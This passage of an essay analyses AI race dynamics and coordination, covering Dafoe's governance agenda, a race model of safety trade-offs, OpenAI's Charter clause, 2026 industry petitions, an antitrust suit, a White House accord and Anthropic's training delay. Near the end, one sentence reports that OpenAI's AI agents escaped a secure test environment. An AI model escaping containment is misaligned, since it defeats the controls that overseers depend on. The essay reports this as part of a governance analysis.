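He expected the problem to be manageable without radical new institutions if the trade-off was modest and small advantages didn't bring large rewards. If the trade-off was steep, he thought more extreme solutions might be necessary. Christiano made almost the same argument about small and large efficiency gaps.

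Dafoe said more about the middle of the range, for which Christiano gave no estimate. He thought companies might already have good reasons to be safe, as bridge builders do, or might acquire them after a few accidents had led to lawsuits, consumer pressure and regulation. The second route requires the small accidents to happen before any irreversible one. Otherwise, overconfidence and the pursuit of profit may lead companies to deploy a finished system that a couple of years' patient work would have made safe.

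#### Verification and institutions

He also asked whether outsiders could tell if an AI was safe, the question on which Wei Dai and Christiano had disagreed. He suggested that separating an AI's objectives from its capabilities might let inspectors check what it was trying to do without learning the technical secrets behind its abilities. He hoped cryptography might similarly allow surveillance that preserved privacy. Researchers had done little of this work by 2018, and detailed verification proposals came years later.

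Dafoe expected international cooperation to begin with norms, continue with weak treaties between a few countries, and end in permanent institutions. Norms can arise without anyone formally agreeing to them, but they are crude. Treaties can say exactly what counts as a violation, but states have to cooperate more to conclude one. He described four kinds of institution, each stronger than the one before:

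1. An agency that sets international safety standards.
2. A body like the World Trade Organization or the IAEA, which also checks compliance and authorises states to impose sanctions.
3. An institution strong enough to enforce the rules itself.
4. An authority that develops the dangerous technology itself and has a monopoly on it.

Dafoe considered a standards agency almost certainly feasible and worth pursuing. A global monopoly had a discouraging precedent. In 1946 the United States proposed that an international Atomic Development Authority control the materials for nuclear weapons, and the plan failed. Dafoe asked what might persuade great powers to give up so much power, and how anyone could stop such an authority from becoming totalitarian. Readers had asked Christiano the same about his imagined agency with exclusive control of chip factories.

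#### When would states cooperate?

Dafoe listed six conditions that would make agreement on AI more likely, and gave a brief judgement of how well AI met them.

| Condition | Dafoe's judgement of AI in 2018 |
|---|---|
| All sides see a strong interest in agreeing | Possibly favourable, if states come to see racing as a threat to human survival and cooperation as hugely beneficial |
| They already trust each other | Fairly favourable, because China and the West got on better than most rivals in past arms races |
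| They agree on what compliance means | Unfavourable |
| Others can check compliance easily, publicly and quickly | Unfavourable, though new technology might help |
| Being cheated does little harm, for instance because a cheat needs a long time to gain an advantage | Unfavourable, though new technology might help |
| There is little other incentive to cheat | Unfavourable |

He thought AI looked worse than other fields on four of the six. The grounds for hope were that states might come to understand the danger, relations with China were tolerable, and engineers might invent better ways to check compliance. Relations with China are now a weaker reason for hope than in 2018, because American export controls have made advanced chips one of the main subjects of rivalry.

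Dafoe thought so much depended on agreement that researchers should study it even if the prospects were poor. He wrote that good institutions were plausibly close to both necessary and sufficient for dealing with the extreme risks, and he feared that without them "nothing short of a technical miracle" might be enough. He offered this as a judgement, without defending it at length. Christiano could have replied that an alignment method that added almost no overhead would not be a miracle, since he saw no fundamental obstacle to one. But Dafoe was also concerned about dangers that such a method would not prevent, including nuclear war between great powers and governments using AI to make themselves impossible to remove.

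### What would good policy require?

Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020) approached coordination by asking what a good outcome would need. They first wrote *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* in 2016 and revised it until 2018. The paper asks how people who already hold certain values should adjust their priorities if superintelligence were on the way, and leaves open which political values are right. It argues that the prospect of superintelligence is a reason for people to attach more importance to solving global coordination problems than they already do.

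Early AI governance researchers worried that developers in a race might spend less on safety research, refuse to wait for tests, and avoid any control method that used extra computing power or made the AI less capable. They also worried that countries might undercut one another's rules, and that superintelligent AI might discover a weapon that was cheap, easy to build and able to destroy humanity. Preventing or containing that weapon could take "extreme and novel forms of global agreement, surveillance, restraint, and cooperation". Christiano's "Handling destructive technology" concerns the same danger, and Bostrom raised it in his 2017 talk as one reason why extreme openness might end in disaster.

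Bostrom and colleagues proposed a requirement they called conditional stabilization. If coordination would otherwise fail catastrophically, somebody must be able to take drastic measures in time, such as creating a singleton, monitoring the whole world intensively, or strictly suppressing dangerous knowledge. They did not claim that the world would need these measures, only that it should have some such option in case it did.

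There are two ways to prepare for the possibility that the world will need stabilising. People can gradually improve existing institutions, which is slow but fairly safe, or they can favour a path that gives one actor overwhelming power to stabilise the world if necessary. The second is close to MIRI's plan for a leading project to stop everybody else from building dangerous AI, and it requires great confidence in whoever has the power. Dafoe's agenda acknowledges the tension between security, which may call for centralised control, and people's freedom and countries' sovereignty.

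Bostrom and colleagues also argued that rivals had a selfish reason to agree early. Nobody yet knows who will build superintelligence, and most people value extra wealth much less once they are already rich. Two equally matched competitors should therefore both prefer a guaranteed half of the gains to an even chance of getting all of them or none. In the race model, a promise to share lowers enmity by making losing less bad. With five ignorant teams and a *μ* of 2, reducing enmity from 1 to 0.5 cuts the risk from 60% to 20%. But this only works if rivals believe the promise, and it could be hard to make a winner with superintelligent AI keep it.

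Some early AI governance researchers also wanted technical safety methods that would make superintelligent AI behave as intended without excessive cost, delay or loss of performance. This is essentially Christiano's competitiveness requirement, though "without excessive cost" is looser than his ideal of no cost.

### How did the two groups differ?

The governance researchers and Christiano agreed about most of the problem. They expected competition to push developers towards unsafe AI, especially if safety were expensive, and believed that humanity would eventually need better global coordination whether or not anybody solved alignment. Like Christiano, Dafoe took seriously the chance of human-level AI within two decades. He cited a survey in which experts put the chance of AI better than all humans at all tasks at about 10% within a decade and 25% within two. In CISAC's *Governing the AI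 Revolution*, the summary of a talk at Stanford, Dafoe said that solutions were needed by an unknown deadline that might be close.

The groups differed mainly over what they thought they could change, and the race model shows how. When teams don't know anyone's capability, including their own, safety depends only on *μ*/(*en*), where *e* is enmity and *n* is the number of teams. With four teams, an enmity of 1 and a *μ* of 1, the chance of disaster is 75%. Merging the four teams into two, halving enmity, or halving what teams gain by cutting precautions (equivalent to doubling *μ*) would each lower it to 50%.

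Armstrong and colleagues proposed reducing the number of teams by encouraging mergers, and reducing enmity by building trust, sharing discoveries and agreeing on common aims. They thought people could do little about *μ* because it depended largely on the technology, and their best suggestion was to steer research towards approaches where recklessness gained little. Christiano tried to change *μ* directly. An alignment method that requires almost no sacrifice leaves a reckless team with almost no advantage, so it makes the race safer regardless of how many competitors there are or how much they dislike each other.

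The model can't be used to determine which measure is the most practical. Merging two companies may be fairly easy, while merging the American and Chinese AI industries is close to impossible. Halving the cost of alignment could take a few years' research, or nobody may ever manage it. Researchers therefore had to judge how tractable each measure was, and in 2018 they had very little evidence for those judgements.

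Training explains much of the remaining difference between governance and alignment researchers. In his agenda, Dafoe called for experts in international relations, national security, economics, public opinion and constitutional design, and he wanted his field to learn from political scientists rather than reinvent good government. Christiano's expertise was in algorithms. Dafoe advised researchers to choose problems according to their comparative advantage, and Christiano told Dai he stayed with alignment for the same reason. On this view, the groups were dividing up the work, and Dafoe's choice of governance does not show that he expected it to succeed.

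The groups also knew each other well. Bostrom thanked Christiano, Dafoe, Shulman and two of DeepMind's founders, Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, for help with the paper on openness. Christiano also commented on the paper about superintelligence and public policy. Dafoe's acknowledgements include Amodei, Olah, Soares, Yudkowsky and Karnofsky. Karnofsky's Open Philanthropy was one of the funders that Dafoe (2018) thanked in *GovAI Annual Report 2018*. These contacts make it unlikely that either group was unaware of the other's arguments, though commenting on a draft doesn't imply agreement with it.

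Christiano and Dafoe had the same doubts about coordination, but Christiano looked for a technical way around them, while Dafoe broke the problem into conditions that researchers could try to improve, such as trust, verification and the time a cheater would need. Even partial success with Dafoe's approach could help, since slightly longer warning of cheating makes an agreement slightly safer. But the approach depended on governments and companies taking up the ideas, and in 2018 Dafoe could report only that their leaders were asking for advice.

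## Could AI developers bind themselves without a treaty?

Developers could also restrain themselves without government involvement, through promises, shared norms or pressure from their own staff. In his Arbital essay, Christiano suspected that AI researchers would coordinate informally, at least to some extent, once the benefits to society were clear.

Christiano was relying on engineers' preference for work that does some good, which makes it harder for unsafe projects to hire. As an invented example, suppose a safe project costs $100 million and its unsafe rival costs $95 million, a quarter of which goes on salaries. If the rival has to pay its engineers 20% more, its costs rise to almost $100 million and it loses nearly all of its advantage. If the unsafe project costs only $10 million, with the same share going on salaries, they would have to rise 37-fold to close the gap. With gaps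 that large, he said he could see things going either way.

Amodei (2026) has since described how such pressure works in practice, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He writes that many recruits joined Anthropic because of one of its responsible practices, and that he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. Once a few have done so, he says, those companies nearly always take more interest in the practice. He calls this a "race to the top", but concedes that it works best for the leading company and that being ahead also accelerates the field.

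Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the recruiting dynamic but suspects some candidates name a practice to fit in at Anthropic. His larger complaint is that Anthropic is racing to superintelligence in order to lead the race to the top, which draws its rivals into both races.

Amodei's account supports Christiano's expectation, at least for precautions that require little sacrifice. A company can publish a risk report to please recruits without falling behind its competitors. The account is much weaker evidence that recruits could make a company slow down. Their influence also depends on companies needing human engineers, so it will shrink if AI takes over more of the research.

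### What did developers promise in 2017?

In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute, a charity concerned with dangerous technologies, brought AI researchers together at Asilomar in California, where they agreed on 23 principles. Under the fifth, "race avoidance", teams developing AI should cooperate actively to avoid cutting corners on safety standards. The signatories included some of the people best placed to start or prevent a race, such as Demis Hassabis of DeepMind, Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI, Elon Musk, and Yann LeCun, who ran Facebook's AI research.

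The principle didn't specify safety standards, a way to check compliance or a penalty. Leading developers gave up nothing by signing it, so their signatures are good evidence that they recognised the problem but little evidence that they would make sacrifices to solve it. Seven months later, the institute published an article about the same principle, Conn's *Can AI Remain Safe as Companies Race to Develop It?* (2017). The article still described developers as having plenty of incentive to be first, because the winner gets the money, prestige and market power.

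The principle also did not call for anyone to slow down. A later OpenAI post, *Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety*, explicitly said that developers cooperate by taking appropriate precautions, not by ceasing to compete. The paper behind the post, *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), argues that many AI companies would prefer to take less risk than competition pushes them to. It lists five conditions that make cooperation more likely: companies trust each other, gain a lot if everyone cooperates, lose little if a rival fails to reciprocate, gain little by failing to reciprocate themselves, and lose a lot if nobody cooperates.

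Competitive alignment would help with two of these conditions. If safety adds almost no cost, a careful company loses little when its rival is careless, and the rival gains little from its carelessness. The paper therefore suggests that Christiano's technical work and voluntary cooperation would reinforce each other.

### The OpenAI Charter

OpenAI went further in April 2018 with its Charter, a statement of the principles it would follow. OpenAI was concerned that the last stage of AGI development could become a race with no time for precautions, so it promised to stop competing with and start assisting any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI before OpenAI did. It would settle the details case by case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

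Few developers have promised so much, but the clause leaves most of the important questions open:

- **Who decides.** The Charter names no outside judge, so the decision falls to OpenAI, which also has the most to lose. The rival has to consent as well, since the details depend on an agreement.
- **Which rivals count.** OpenAI doesn't define "value-aligned" or "safety-conscious", and it could refuse to help a project by deciding that the project was neither.
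- **What counts as success.** The Charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. It doesn't explain how to measure this, or whose forecast of the next two years to use.
- **What OpenAI would give up.** Assistance could mean lending a few researchers or handing over all its chips. Ceasing to compete could mean ending one research programme or withdrawing every product.

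The clause also depends on one project being clearly ahead. In a close race, two companies could each have a better-than-even chance of building AGI within two years, and each could honestly believe it would finish first. Suppose one is 22 months away and the other 24. Nobody can forecast AGI to within two months, so the clause would give the second company no clear reason to stop.

Even if OpenAI kept its promise, AI development might not slow down, because the promise binds OpenAI only when it is behind and makes its resources available to the leader. The promise could still make the race safer by removing the leader's closest rival. In the race model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, suppose three hostile teams know one another's capabilities, which are 1.9, 1.8 and 1.3. The leader is only 0.1 ahead, so it can make its AI at most 10% safe without letting a rival overtake it. If the second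 team withdraws, the lead grows to 0.6 and that limit rises to 60%.

There is no public record of OpenAI invoking the clause. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023) still cited it, together with a cap on investors' returns, as part of a structure meant to align the company's incentives with a good outcome. A new statement of principles in April 2026 left the clause out. *OpenAI just changed its principles* (Desmarais, 2026) concluded that OpenAI would no longer step aside, but the Charter was still on the company's website that June with the clause intact.

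The 2026 principles contain a vaguer promise. OpenAI expects to work with governments, international agencies and other AGI projects to sufficiently solve serious safety problems before proceeding further. This could cover a joint slowdown, which the Charter doesn't mention, but it lacks even a rough trigger like the Charter's. OpenAI also promised to be open about when and how its principles change.

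The clause's history gives the doubters some support, because a promise hardly binds a company that wrote it, interprets it and can rewrite it. But the history isn't evidence that OpenAI broke the promise. OpenAI would have broken it by accepting that a suitable rival was ahead and continuing to compete, and the Charter is too vague for an outsider to show that this happened.

### From the 2023 letter to the 2026 letter

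In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, but no leading laboratory did so.

The July 2026 petition *Pacing the Frontier* came from employees of the AI companies. Its first 1,386 signers included the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, a co-founder of DeepMind and several founders of Anthropic. Amodei, Olah and Schulman, who wrote "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) with three others, signed too.

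The signatories accept most of the earlier diagnosis, and add that the world has neither the technical nor the political tools to set the pace of the whole field. They call for an international effort to develop those tools. They are therefore asking for the ability to slow down later, without committing anyone to do so now.

Leo Gao, an OpenAI employee, commented that no actor was willing to stop unilaterally. Schulman, by then chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, signed partly because the statement would help establish common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows the others are worried, and knows that the others know this too. This matters if developers are in a stag hunt, where each holds back only if it thinks the others probably will too. He also wanted laboratories to start designing ways to coordinate before the government became involved.

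The signatures and comments were personal and didn't commit the signatories' employers. Meta's chief scientist signed in July, yet Zuckerberg rejected a coordinated slowdown in September. Still, Christiano had counted on these engineers' preferences, and more than a thousand of them were publicly asking for something their employers might find expensive.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, the essay that set off September's endorsements, Amodei (2026) explained why he had come to support slowing down. He wrote that a pause made little sense in 2023 because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of later ones, and he compared studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. By 2026, he thought, models had become an almost endless source of insight into what goes wrong, and AI had begun to speed up its own development. He argued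 that an extra year or two before models reached critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk.

In 2017, Amodei worried that an early delay would only postpone the crunch. If he now believes the crunch has arrived, the same reasoning favours slowing down, so his position has changed less than it seems. He has more clearly changed his mind about his own influence, since he used to treat the field's pace as beyond his control.

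The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Musk's SpaceXAI backed Amodei's proposals the same day. Their support is hard to reconcile with a strong version of the doubt, in which competition stops rivals from even asking for restraint. It fits Christiano's version better, because he had expected some cooperation once its benefits were clear, although he was writing about researchers rather than chief executives.

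### Does the law allow rivals to slow down together?

Six days after the endorsements, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued the companies behind those products. They argue that the companies broke antitrust law, which forbids competitors from agreeing to limit competition, and that slower progress would give subscribers less for their money (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They want to represent all paying subscribers in the United States. Their evidence includes Amodei's essay, his rivals' replies and the employees' statement from July.

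According to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), the plaintiffs object only to a private agreement among rivals. They don't object to a company slowing down on its own, or to companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation. Their lead lawyer argues that leaving safety to self-serving agreements between powerful companies could get everyone killed.

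If the plaintiffs are right, the law lets a careful developer hold back alone, which Christiano expected to fail, but forbids developers from agreeing to hold back together, which might work. The OpenAI Charter has the same problem, since antitrust authorities might well investigate an agreement to stop competing with a rival and help it instead.

*Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) describes concern inside the laboratories that working together on safety could attract regulators' attention, and notes that Anthropic had asked for guidance on what the law permits. Amodei wrote in his September essay that some useful forms of coordination would need government support.

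The suit contains only allegations, so it doesn't establish that coordination is illegal, and companies that praise one another's proposals in public have not necessarily agreed to anything. But the threat of a lawsuit could discourage companies from turning general support into specific limits. This obstacle differs from the ones Christiano stressed because governments could remove it fairly easily, by telling companies what they may discuss.

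### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that the one-page document calls for four layers of controls and auditing, including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards. Trump called the accord "morally binding", and *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary. Its vague reference to future laws or regulations leaves room for a tougher federal regime.

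The six signatories include competitors, and the chief executives of two of them, Meta and Nvidia, saw no need for a slowdown. The signatories were still willing, at least on paper, to accept outside evaluators. In his exchange with Wei Dai, Christiano had suggested occasional intensive audits to make skimping on safety unprofitable, but those audits would have been backed by a regulator. The accord is voluntary, so a company that broke its promise by ignoring a bad report would not be breaking the law.

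The accord doesn't limit how fast anyone may develop AI. Basu sums up its terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing. It is therefore little evidence of whether companies would keep a promise to slow down, since they haven't made one. Amodei, who signed it, called it only "a start". The accord also leaves out Chinese developers, and The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reports that Trump rejected calls to cooperate with them when he announced the accord.

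### What did Anthropic's delay achieve?

On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. Anthropic wanted time to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the delay would last at least six weeks and that Anthropic would extend it if necessary. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company also moved more than 100 technical staff from advancing its models to projects such as alignment.

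No incident had forced the delay, whereas OpenAI paused training in September after its AI agents escaped a secure test environment. It was the second such pause that Fortune reported.

Amodei called a six-week delay very substantial, since the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic were three months ahead, the delay would use up almost half its lead. But *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) reports modelling by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect.

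The six-week pause sets Anthropic back only a few days, largely because the company stopped one training run and not its research. Its staff can keep testing ideas, often with the help of models they already have, and start the delayed run with better methods.

Anthropic also began an experiment that may matter more. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it won't use the model for research on making future models more capable. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. The table gives Lifland's estimates of what such waits would achieve if developers kept to them throughout the period of rapid progress. It also includes a separate calculation for superintelligence from *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026).

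| Length of wait | Delay until AI fully automates AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all white-collar work | Delay until superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60–90 days | about 2 months | 3.5–5 months | 126 days (for a 60-day wait) |

The total can exceed a single wait because each new generation of models has to wait. It doesn't grow much further because, as Gould and Bostock explain, researchers keep using the best model already in use, which is only slightly worse. The two calculations aren't independent, since both use the AI Futures Project's model. Neither result comes near the extra year or two Amodei hoped for.

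Critics thought the 14 days were absurdly short. Häggström had earlier compared Amodei's plan to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon and slowing from 90 km/h to 50. After reading the new figures, he changed the 50 to 85 in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026).

Other readers wondered whether the delay was real. One commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) asked whether Anthropic had simply finished pretraining one generation of models and would spend the time on later stages of their training. Another replied that an insider would probably expose such a deception. Anthropic has also begun giving outside evaluators roughly the same access as employees, which should make its promises easier to check.

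Parekh (2026) reports in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading after it announced the delay. Caution may therefore cost a company less than the doubters feared, though investors may have liked something else in the announcement or thought the delay too short to matter.

The small effect is roughly what Christiano's argument predicts for one developer acting alone, which loses much of its lead while other developers continue. But days of delay are an incomplete measure, because Anthropic's stated purpose was to make one model safer and harder to steal. If Anthropic succeeds, the six weeks may have been worthwhile even if dangerous capabilities arrive no later.

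The delay could also achieve more if others copied it. *Racing to Ruin*, a paper that Anthropic co-founder Clark summarises in his newsletter *Import AI 468*, models two firms whose technology becomes more likely to cause a disaster as it advances. Each would like the other to stop first. A firm that stops first is gambling that its rival is rational and will follow once it finds out.

If the firms trust each other very little, they always race until the disaster happens. With moderate trust they may stop at once or race until the disaster happens, and with high trust two rational firms almost always stop. Faster news of what a rival is doing helps in the end, but at moderate trust it can first do harm, because each firm loses less by waiting to see whether the other has stopped.

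On this view, Anthropic made a small first move, and by early December it was too soon to know whether its rivals would follow. Anthropic also risked little. Amodei still considers a complete halt infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

Competition from China also limits what American companies could achieve together. Amodei estimates that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese developers, so even if they all kept an agreement, they could gain at most a year before the Chinese caught up, unless export controls widened the gap. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, and that this probably requires an international agreement. Amodei's plan ends with coordination between democratic and authoritarian governments, which he expects to be hard to verify.
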